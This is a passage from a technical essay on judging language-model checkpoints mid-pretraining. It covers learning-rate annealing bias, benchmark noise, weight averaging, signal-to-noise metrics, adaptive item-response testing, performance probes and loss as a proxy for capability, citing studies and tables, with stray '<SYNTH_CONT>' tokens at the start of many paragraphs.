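The annealed model has moved less far, which raises its loss slightly, but annealing lowers the loss by several times that amount. At a constant learning rate, the loss would not reach 2.778 until about step 34,000. An evaluator who tested the unannealed model at step 20,000 would therefore underrate it by the equivalent of about 14,000 training steps.

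How the bias changes over a run depends on the learning rate schedule. If the learning rate stays at its peak, as it did for the largest K2-Horizon model, nearly every pretraining checkpoint has the full bias. If it decreases gradually, as in Olmo 3, the bias is large early and shrinks later. Part of the improvement between an early and a late checkpoint then comes from the lower learning rate rather than from the additional text.

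### What a checkpoint missed in EvoLM

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how much an unfinished learning-rate schedule affects test scores. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete schedule that ended in a low learning rate. They also trained a model on 160 billion tokens and took checkpoints from it at 20 and 40 billion. This matched each shorter run with a checkpoint that had processed the same amount of text but was only partway through its schedule.

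They tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science. Then they gave every model the same brief fine-tuning on 100,000 worked examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The columns for 16 attempts count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. All figures are percentages.

| | Multiple choice | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, 16 attempts | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, 16 attempts |
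|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The complete run scored higher in all ten comparisons, but by very different margins. On multiple choice, the checkpoints were only about a third of a point behind. With a single attempt at mathematics, the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. MATH has 437 test problems at level 1, so scores of 2.75 and 2.52 per cent mean 12 correct answers against 11. The results for 16 attempts are more reliable, and they show the checkpoints scoring between a sixth and nearly a half lower.

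The trend is more worrying than the gap. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, the checkpoints gained three points on multiple choice but got worse at mathematics in three of the four columns. The complete runs show almost no change in mathematics, but anyone who followed the long run through these two checkpoints might have concluded that more pretraining was making the model worse at it.

Annealing may explain only part of this. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to two things the checkpoints had not yet gone through, the lowering of the learning rate and the repetition of data, but did not test them separately. It is also unclear why mathematics scores fell short by so much more than multiple-choice scores. One possible reason is that the checkpoints were fine-tuned before the mathematics tests, and unannealed weights may respond less well to fine-tuning.

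### Is there a standard correction?

If annealing always lowered the loss by the same percentage, evaluators could test unannealed checkpoints and adjust the result. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* that it does. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of masked or random tokens and repairs it over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The team trained models with 25 and 85 million weights, with and without annealing over the last fifth of the run, at several batch sizes and run lengths. Annealing improved the loss by 2.45 per cent (99 per cent confidence interval ±0.138 points) and hardly changed which learning rate and batch size worked best.

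They report that the same correction holds for their models with 3 and 10 billion weights. This evidence is weaker because they had no unannealed versions of those models at the end of training, so they estimated the losses of such versions by extending the loss curve from the steps just before annealing.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, re-examined the claim with ordinary left-to-right models. They trained six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion weights, on up to 300 billion tokens, and found that the gain from annealing was not constant. Annealing generally helped more when the learning rate was higher, the batches were smaller or training was further along. It also helped larger models more than smaller ones at the same settings.

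In the toy model, excess loss is proportional to both $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$, and smaller batches give noisier directions. This suggests that annealing removes more jitter when the learning rate is higher or the batches are smaller. The formula from Tissue and colleagues also implies a larger gain from annealing in longer runs. With their fitted numbers, annealing over the last fifth of a run lowers the loss by 0.050 for 20,000 steps and by 0.069 for 60,000.

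The two groups may disagree partly because they used different kinds of model or chose their settings differently. The disagreement does not seem to come from one group reporting percentages and the other absolute differences. Larger models have lower losses, so a constant percentage gain would be slightly smaller in absolute terms for them, but Ajroldi and colleagues found a larger one. Their evidence is more relevant to the left-to-right models that most developers train, and it is a reason not to borrow a correction from somebody else's run.

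They also found that the best learning rate after annealing was up to four times the best rate before it. Comparing models before annealing can therefore produce the wrong ranking as well as the wrong scores. Suppose a developer trains the same model at two learning rates and tests both halfway. The model with the lower rate may be ahead only because it jitters less, and then fall behind once both are annealed.

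### Chance in the choice of questions

Even a fully annealed model gets a score that depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain. If a model would answer a share $p$ of all similar questions correctly, and the test has $n$ of them, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 questions and a score of 25 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 200} = 0.031$, or about 3.1 points. The usual 95 per cent range is roughly two standard errors either side, from 19 to 31 per cent. On a test with four options per question, guessing would also score 25 per cent on average, so an early checkpoint that scores 29 per cent may or may not have learned anything. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,875 questions.

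Repeating the test, as the K2 Team did with GPQA Diamond, averages out random variation in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the random error that comes from the choice of questions.

Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat safer when both are scored on the same questions, because a set that is too hard is too hard for both. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how many answers changed. Suppose that on a 200-question test, a later checkpoint gets 20 questions right that the earlier one got wrong, and 14 wrong that the earlier one got right. The score rises by 6 questions, or 3 points. The standard error of this difference is about $\sqrt{20+14}/200$, or 2.9 points, so the rise could easily be chance. If the later checkpoint had gained 6 questions and lost none, the standard error would be only 1.2 points, and the same rise would be much more convincing. Readers can't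 distinguish these two cases if evaluators publish only the total scores.

### Scores that change from checkpoint to checkpoint

Models gain and lose correct answers all the time during training. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion weights through training on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code. They tested at least 500 checkpoints of each model, mostly about 1,000 steps apart, on nine kinds of task.

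The 13-billion-weight model's scores improved over the long run but fluctuated in every category except translation. Its answers to many individual questions still switched between right and wrong long after the early part of training. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the multiple-choice score had a mean of 50.7 and a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so two of these checkpoints picked at random would typically differ by about three points. A little of the spread may be real improvement. The average over all the categories was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, because rises in one category partly cancel falls in another.

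Using a larger model may not solve the problem. Nishida and colleagues measured the average change in score between consecutive checkpoints, and separately how much the answers themselves changed. Neither fell consistently as the models grew. Their largest model is small by current standards, though, so we don't know whether the same is true of the biggest systems.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such movements can produce a false finding. Earlier researchers had claimed that a short warm-up on artificial sequences of interlocking brackets gives a model a better start in learning grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models of three billion weights with and without the warm-up, and compared them on BLiMP, a test in which a model chooses the grammatical sentence from each of many pairs.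 The table gives the warmed-up model's advantage in points for two bodies of training text.

| Tokens of training | C4 (web text only) | Marin (mostly web text) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| 42 billion | +3.1 | −10.3 |
| 63 billion | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| 84 billion | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| 100 billion | −15.5 | −0.6 |

A researcher who stopped at 42 billion tokens of C4 would have seen a gain of three points at two checkpoints in a row. Over all five checkpoints, the average is a loss of 2.5 points, most of it from the last one. BLiMP has about 67,000 sentence pairs, so the standard error from question sampling is well below one point. That is too small to explain these swings, so many answers must have changed together.

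The warmed-up models, by contrast, had a higher average across ten general benchmarks at all ten of these checkpoints, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Scores on some tests fluctuate far more than on others, relative to the progress the tests are supposed to detect.

For their main results, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps over the second half of training instead of relying on a single one. They called a gain stable only if its mean was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints. BLiMP scores improved in nine of twelve combinations of model size and training text, but only one of the nine gains was stable. Ten of the twelve differences in the general average were stable by the same test.

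Their rule is a sensible but lenient filter. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history, so six of them provide less evidence than six independent measurements. The checkpoints also come from a single run, and a run with a different random start might settle at a different level. Yamaguchi and colleagues had the resources to repeat only one of their comparisons with several random starts.

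### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to avoid the annealing bias is to train a side branch. The developer copies a checkpoint, trains the copy a little further while lowering its learning rate, and tests the result. The main run continues at the high rate. This measures how the model would perform if training stopped around that point, without a correction factor.

Frequent annealing requires a lot of computation. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, Ajroldi and colleagues annealed over the last 20 per cent of each token budget. With branches at up to nine budgets and many combinations of settings, they estimated that the annealing runs used roughly 79 per cent of their total computation. Under the same 20 per cent rule, a branch ending halfway through a 15-trillion-token pretraining run would require 1.5 trillion additional tokens, or a tenth of pretraining, for a single test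 point.

The developer also has to decide which text to train the branch on. Keeping the earlier mixture isolates the effect of annealing. But many developers, including the K2 Team, switch to more carefully selected text when they lower the learning rate, and a branch trained on the earlier mixture would then underestimate the final model's capability. Training the branch on the selected text gives a better forecast, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the text and how much from the lower rate.

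Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints can substitute for annealing and takes much less compute. The evaluator averages each weight across the checkpoints and tests the resulting model. In the toy example, suppose four checkpoints have weights of −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. Each checkpoint has some excess loss, but the average weight is zero, which is the best value. Overshoots in opposite directions cancel, much as they do when annealing lets the weights settle.

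Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested checkpoint averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. The averaged checkpoints performed about as well as a separate run with a shorter annealing schedule, and they reached a target score in 78 per cent of the usual number of steps. However, models trained at a constant learning rate and then averaged ended up worse than annealed models on every task except one, where the results varied too much to tell. Averaging therefore removes some of the bias, but probably not all of it. None of the seven tasks involved a large language model.

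In language models, averaging appears to at least steady the scores. Nishida and colleagues averaged between 2 and 20 neighbouring checkpoints of their 13-billion-weight model. The averaged models' scores fluctuated less and were slightly higher in most categories, and averaging more checkpoints generally helped more. They did not compare the averaged models with annealed branches, so their results do not show how much of the bias remained.

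Weight averaging requires no extra training, but the developer must have kept the checkpoints. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping found that a window of about 1 per cent of the run worked best. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that would be 4,500 steps. The K2 Team usually kept checkpoints about 5,000 steps apart, so a window that long would rarely contain two checkpoints to average.

The evaluator can instead combine the checkpoints' results without averaging their weights. For multiple-choice tests, Nishida and colleagues let several checkpoints vote on each answer, which made individual answers more stable than weight averaging did but raised the scores less. The simplest method is to test several neighbouring checkpoints separately and average their scores. Both methods require testing every checkpoint used, whereas an averaged model needs only one test.

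Averaging the scores of several checkpoints smooths out fluctuations, but if all of them are still unannealed, the full bias remains. The average also describes the model as it was in the middle of the window, which is slightly out of date if the model is improving quickly. And if five checkpoints all take the same 200 questions, the choice of questions affects all five scores in much the same way, so averaging hardly reduces the standard error of 3.1 points. The evaluator would do better to put some of the testing budget into a longer test.

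## Which tests give a useful signal early in training?

A longer test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help much when the model is guessing on nearly every question, which is common early in training on hard benchmarks. Ciarfaglia and colleagues tracked their Italian model on a fixed part of MMLU through its 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The early checkpoints scored about 25 per cent, no better than guessing among the four options. By the end of pretraining, the score had risen to about 55 per cent. Perplexity on English and Italian text fell throughout, so the model was already learning while its MMLU score was still close to chance.

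A model that scores at chance may not know the answers yet, may know some of them but be unable to choose from lettered options, or may be making progress that the scoring rule doesn't count. For example, over a month of training, the probability a model assigns to the right answer might rise from 5 to 25 per cent while one wrong answer stays at 30 per cent. The model has improved a great deal, but it would still choose the wrong answer, so its accuracy on this question remains zero.

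### What makes an early test useful

Researchers who design early tests look for four properties. A model's scores should be clearly above chance, rise steadily as training continues, and vary little between neighbouring checkpoints. A model that outscores another early in training should also outscore it later.

Two statistics help to check for these properties. Spearman's rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise with training. It is 1 if every checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, and about 0 if there is no trend. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models:

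$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number that are in opposite orders. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

Stable rankings matter most to someone who cares about the finished model, but evaluators can't confirm them until later checkpoints exist. A test can also have all four properties and still measure the wrong thing.

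*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to design early tests of scientific knowledge, which tried to deal with both problems. (NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference, and E2LM stands for Early Training Evaluation of Language Models.) The organisers, most of them from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, trained a deep and a wide model at each of three sizes (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights) on 1 trillion tokens. They gave entrants the checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens and hid the later ones so that nobody could tailor a test to them.

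Half of an entry's score is for signal quality, which combines the Spearman correlation between training progress and test scores with a measure of how closely each score resembles those from a few checkpoints before. Another 40 per cent is for subject matter. The organisers trained one model on a mixture rich in educational pages, code and mathematics, and another on ordinary web pages. A test earns more points the further the first model scores above the second. The remaining 10 per cent is for ranking consistency. If the deep version leads the wide one on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens, it should still lead between 200 billion and 1 trillion, and the same applies if the wide version leads.

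That is a small weight for the only criterion that covers training beyond 200 billion tokens. But with just two versions of each size, a test that ranked them at random would be right about half the time, so a heavier weight might mostly have favored tests that were right by chance.

The organisers' trials show why they needed the subject-matter criterion. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene, gave a useful signal from early in training. But the model trained on science-rich text and the one trained on web pages scored about the same on it. The science-rich text clearly helped on a reworded version of MMLU, so a developer who relied on HellaSwag would have wrongly concluded that the choice of text made no difference.

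The reworded version, MMLU-var, removes the lettered options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. On standard MMLU, the organisers could hardly tell their models apart until about 180 billion tokens, when one of the 3-billion-parameter models began to score higher than the rest. On MMLU-var, the models ranked in order of size, and the deep and wide versions of each size also scored differently. Both tests cover the same subject matter, so much of the trouble with standard MMLU was its format. Yagoubi and colleagues note that models typically become good at lettered multiple choice late in training, for example after 1 trillion tokens.

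### Measuring signal against noise

Much early testing helps developers choose training data. They train small models on several bodies of text, see which does best, and use that text for the large model. The method works only if the small models' ranking carries over to large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to tell which benchmarks allow this:

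$$\text{signal} = \frac{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}{\bar m} \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar m}$$

The signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the mean score of those models. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. The useful quantity is the ratio of signal to noise.

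Suppose that models score between 30 and 40 on one benchmark, and that a typical model's score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ratio of the range to the standard deviation is 10. On another benchmark, the scores run only from 60 to 64, but the standard deviation is 0.2, so the ratio is 20. The second benchmark is better for comparing models, even though its scores are closer together.

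Heineman and colleagues used 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (465 according to their introduction, 375 according to their abstract). For their main test, they took models trained on 25 different bodies of text and checked how often the benchmark scores of small models, with 60 to 750 million weights, put two texts in the same order as the scores of models with a billion weights. They call this share decision accuracy, and random guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

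Measuring the variation between training runs takes a lot of compute because it means repeating the run. Heineman and colleagues also found a way to estimate this noise from a single run. They trained 20 extra billion-weight models, half with different starting weights and half with the text in a different order. The variation between these runs correlated strongly with the variation across the final checkpoints of a single run, so a developer with one run and some saved checkpoints can get a fair idea of which benchmarks are noisy.

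Their most effective improvement was to measure bits-per-byte instead of whether the model answered correctly. Bits-per-byte is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In English text, a byte is usually one character. This measure is a form of loss computed on test answers, and it changes even when the model's final choice does not. In the table, decision accuracy is how accurately models with 150 million weights predict the ranking of models with a billion.

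| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
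| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. With the usual scoring, the small models' ranking in mathematics was no better than chance.

However, decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models. The 90 per cent for competition mathematics therefore means that bits-per-byte in small models predicted bits-per-byte in larger ones. It does not show which of the larger models would solve more problems, because a model can assign a fairly high probability to a written solution without being able to produce one.

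Heineman and colleagues also found that removing the worst parts of a benchmark can improve it. On MMLU, the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. Faulty questions were probably part of the reason. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 per cent of the questions contain errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

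Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helped, raising decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. The researchers then compared rankings of billion-weight models partway through training with their final ranking. Smoothing the scores over earlier checkpoints made the early ranking a better predictor of the final one at almost every point in the run.

### How the choice of setup can reverse a ranking

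After choosing the questions, an evaluator has to decide how to present them and how to turn the answers into a score. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show that these decisions can change the conclusion entirely. They used two setups to compare six Norwegian models of 2 billion weights that differed only in their training text. Both setups used the same benchmark and gave the model five solved examples before each question.

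The first setup compared the probabilities of the full answers and counted how often the correct one had the highest probability. The second listed the options with letters and recorded the probability of the correct one. The setups also rescaled and averaged the scores differently. At the end of training, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the six models was −0.6, which means the setups agreed on the order of only three of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first in one ranking and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

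To find out which decisions matter, Qian and colleagues tested 26 models of this size on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, with 11 checkpoints per model. They judged each setup by three measures: how steadily scores rose, how far the best model was above chance relative to the noise, and how well rankings held from one checkpoint to the next. Then they compared pairs of setups that differed in only one decision and counted how often each option did better.

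Scoring by the probability assigned to the correct answer won 93 per cent of its comparisons, while scoring by plain accuracy won 6 per cent. Comparing full answers without showing the model the alternatives won 76 per cent, against 20 per cent for lettered options. Five solved examples worked better than none, and several wordings of the prompt worked better than one. Both of the setups that gave conflicting results for the Norwegian models therefore combined a good choice with a poor one. A developer doesn't need to try every combination, because when Qian and colleagues picked the best option for each decision separately, the resulting setup ranked sixth out of 264.

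The advice changes as models grow. Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on checkpoints of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained on between 6 and 15 trillion tokens. Accuracy was now the better measure in 37 per cent of its comparisons, and lettered options in 38 per cent. The probability of the correct answer was still the best measure overall, but its share fell to 63 per cent. They treat this shift as suggestive because they tested only three larger models, which also differed in design and training data. The shift fits the competition organisers' observation that models learn to handle lettered options late.

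There is no independent way to check which setup is right, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. A setup can produce smooth curves and stable rankings while measuring something narrow, as happened with HellaSwag in the competition.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at Inclusion AI chose benchmarks for Ling 2.0, a series of open models with up to 1 trillion weights. The team scored each candidate on how stable it was during training and how well its results agreed with performance after post-training, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation. It kept only benchmarks that passed on both, and tried to make the others usable by adding light instructions and examples to the prompt or by turning questions into fill-in-the-blank form. It also averaged the weights of recent checkpoints and gave models several attempts at each problem.

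Agreement with post-training results is closer than a smooth curve to what most evaluators want. But a developer can measure it only on models that have already been through post-training, so a benchmark chosen this way may fail if the next model's post-training is very different. The Ling Team's account of the method gives no figures for how well the chosen benchmarks worked.

### Matching the questions to the checkpoint

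All these methods give every checkpoint the same questions. This is wasteful over a long training run, because questions of about the right difficulty for an early checkpoint are trivial for a late one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution from educational testing, where a computer can choose each candidate's next question based on their answers so far. "Fluid" refers to the changing set of questions, not to Cattell's fluid intelligence.

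The method rests on item response theory, which treats the result of each question as a matter of probability. The version that Hofmann and colleagues use has two parameters per question:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

$P$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\theta$ is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, $b$, is on the same scale as ability, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a$, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. Strong models get a question with low discrimination wrong almost as often as weak ones do, perhaps because the answer key is wrong.

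Hofmann and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ for every question from the published results of 102 base models on six benchmarks. They left out the models they intended to test and any close relatives. With $a$ and $b$ fixed, they could estimate a new model's ability by finding the value of $\theta$ that best explains its right and wrong answers.

This puts models on a common scale even when they take different questions. Suppose all the questions have the same discrimination, and two models each get half of their questions right. If the first model's questions have difficulty 0 and the second's have difficulty 2, the models have abilities of about 0 and 2 respectively, even though their accuracy is the same.

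The remaining problem is which questions to ask. The program chooses them by their Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

Suppose a model with ability $\theta = 0$ answers two questions, both with discrimination $a = 1.5$. For the question with difficulty 0, $P = 0.5$ and the information is $2.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5625$. For the question with difficulty 2, $P = 1/(1+e^{3}) = 0.0474$ and the information is $2.25 \times 0.0474 \times 0.9526$, or about 0.102. The easier question gives about 5.5 times as much information. The model was almost certain to get the harder one wrong, so the evaluator would learn very little from seeing it fail.

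Information adds up across questions, so 20 well-matched questions provide about as much as 110 of the harder ones. For questions of the right difficulty, information is proportional to the square of the discrimination $a$, so a question with $a = 0.5$ carries a ninth as much information as one with $a = 1.5$.

Every test begins with the same question. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. A wrong answer usually leads to an easier question and a right answer to a harder one. The test ends after a set number of questions.

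Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six open models, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints of each. Five of the models had roughly 3 to 7 billion weights, and one had 65 billion. The benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's grid puzzles. To see which part of the method mattered, they also scored randomly chosen questions on the ability scale.

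| Method | Questions per benchmark | Rank error | Up-and-down movement | Upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 50 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Random questions, ability scale | 50 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 50 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| Random questions, accuracy | 500 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| Random questions, ability scale | 500 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 500 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

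Rank error is the average distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that is supposed to test the same ability. Up-and-down movement is the total size of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run, so a steady climb would score about 1. Lower is better for both measures. The last column is a Spearman correlation, for which higher is better.

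On all three measures, 50 well-chosen questions beat 500 random ones scored by accuracy. The ability scale accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, but the reduction in noise comes mostly from the choice of questions, since with 500 random questions the ability scale is slightly noisier than plain accuracy.

The method also mostly avoids mislabelled questions. A test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled ones on average when the method chose them, compared with 0.75 when they were chosen at random. Late in training, the method can also detect progress that accuracy doesn't show. Over the last 30 per cent of one model's run, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 chosen questions kept rising.

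The formula doesn't account for guessing, which matters particularly for early checkpoints. According to the formula, a very weak model's chance of success approaches zero, but a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. A lucky guess on a hard question can therefore distort the program's estimate of the model's ability. Psychologists sometimes add a third parameter to account for guessing. The results suggest that the problem was not serious on average, but an ability estimate deserves caution when it is based on a handful of answers with accuracy near chance.

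The method also depends on the models used to calibrate it. If none of the 102 models solved certain questions, the program cannot rank those questions by difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach them, and the test would lose precision there. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration with results from newer models. Evaluators could not use the method on a newly written or secret test until enough models had taken it.

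### Predicting the score without running the test

Some tests are slow because the model has to write long answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) try to predict the result from the model's hidden states as it reads the question. Hidden states are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. Liu and colleagues train a much smaller network, called a probe, to turn these numbers into a probability that the model would answer correctly.

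The developer has a checkpoint answer each training question several times. If it gets a question right in six of eight attempts, the target for that question is 0.75. The probe then learns to predict these targets from the checkpoint's hidden states. The best design, called a submodel probe, has a small layer for each layer of the checkpoint. Each small layer combines the previous one's output with the checkpoint's compressed hidden states at that depth. Once trained, the probe can estimate the chance of success on new questions without the checkpoint writing an answer.

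Liu and colleagues tested the probe mainly on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, using MMLU and five benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and programming. They report AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At step 800,000, the probe averaged 0.789, compared with 0.580 for a baseline that predicted success from the model's loss. The probe did worst on MMLU, at 0.674.

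A probe would be of little use if the developer had to retrain it for every checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues trained one at step 200,000, its AUROC was 0.764 on the same checkpoint and 0.751 on the last checkpoint of pretraining. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the final checkpoint. A different design, which adapted the main model's weights, lost much more accuracy as those weights changed.

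Testing an Olmo checkpoint took three minutes with the probe instead of about 47. These times exclude preparation. With the numbers of questions that Liu and colleagues list, the developer must generate about 236,000 answers to collect the targets, then train the probe. The method therefore saves time only if the developer tests many checkpoints. It saves the most time on models that reason at length before answering, for which each test was over 200 times as fast.

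The transfer results are weaker evidence than they seem, because AUROC measures how well the probe sorts questions, not how well it estimates the checkpoint's overall score. A probe that had only learned to recognise questions that are easy for almost any model would keep a good AUROC on later checkpoints, even if it could not tell whether the model had improved. Neither the loss baseline nor the simpler linear probe in the main comparison rules this out.

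Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests the worry is justified. They damaged the step-800,000 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, then compared its real scores with the probe's predictions.

| Checkpoint | Real average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Small amount of noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Larger amount of noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

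The larger amount of noise lowered the model's actual score by more than 20 points but its predicted score by only six. The AUROC of the probe trained on that checkpoint fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. Liu and colleagues present the probe as a low-compute warning signal for serious damage, and its prediction did move in the right direction. But an evaluator who needed to know how much a checkpoint had changed would still have to run the test.

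### The missing evidence from frontier models

Nobody has published figures showing that these methods work on the largest systems at the leading laboratories. Yagoubi and colleagues used models of up to 3 billion weights, and Qian and colleagues went up to 9 billion. Heineman and colleagues predicted rankings only for models of a billion weights. Liu and colleagues also tried their probes on a 32-billion-weight model, and Hofmann and colleagues tested models of up to 65 billion. Ling 2.0 is much larger, but its developers describe their selection method without measuring how well it works.

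Model size could change the results in either direction. The advantage of avoiding lettered options was smaller at 9 billion weights than at 2 billion, and it may disappear in much larger models. MMLU may also stop being hard before training ends, as it did for the largest K2-Horizon model. For a model like that, the tests with scores near zero are more likely to involve long tasks, such as repairing a large program using tools.

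These methods are hard to apply to long projects that no model has completed. Measuring bits-per-byte requires a correct answer, but a long project can have many acceptable outcomes. Item response theory cannot grade the difficulty of tasks that every earlier model has failed. A probe needs examples of both success and failure, and a checkpoint that never succeeds supplies only failures. Evaluators could break a project into smaller steps that some checkpoints can already do, but they would have to show that success on the steps predicts success on the whole project.

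## Can prediction loss stand in for general capability?

A developer can compute loss at every step of a training run, even while the model fails every task in a difficult benchmark, so loss is nearly always available as interim evidence. How much developers can infer from it about general capability depends on whether models with the same loss can do the same things.

Pretraining loss may not be a good measure of general capability, because it is an average over every token in the training text, and answers to exam questions make up a tiny part of that text. A model could lower its loss by getting better at predicting recipes and match reports without getting any better at algebra.

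### Models of different sizes at equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such a gap and mostly did not find one. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The two smaller models processed 3 trillion tokens each and the largest 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on it, six in each language. The tests covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, what pronouns refer to, exams and school mathematics.

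The three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. The smaller models needed more text to reach a given loss, but once they reached it, they scored about as well as the larger ones. The Spearman correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag. Some correlation is inevitable, because loss falls and scores rise in nearly any successful run. The overlap between models of different sizes is more informative, because training doesn't guarantee it.

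A second experiment used 28 models trained from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning rate schedule ended at its own token count, so these were completed runs. These models also largely shared a curve. Unfinished checkpoints from the same runs showed the same trend with more scatter, which suggests that annealing the learning rate mostly moves a model along the curve rather than off it.

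Du and colleagues also read the losses and scores of Meta's four LLaMA models off published graphs. Most of the points again lay on one curve. The exception was the 65-billion-weight model, which scored lower in the first tenth of its training than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed the graphs, but they had no checkpoints to test this. The exception complicates interim assessment because it involves the largest model at the earliest stage of training.

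### A threshold on the harder tests

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts), all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. None of the 28 smaller runs clearly improved on these four tests.

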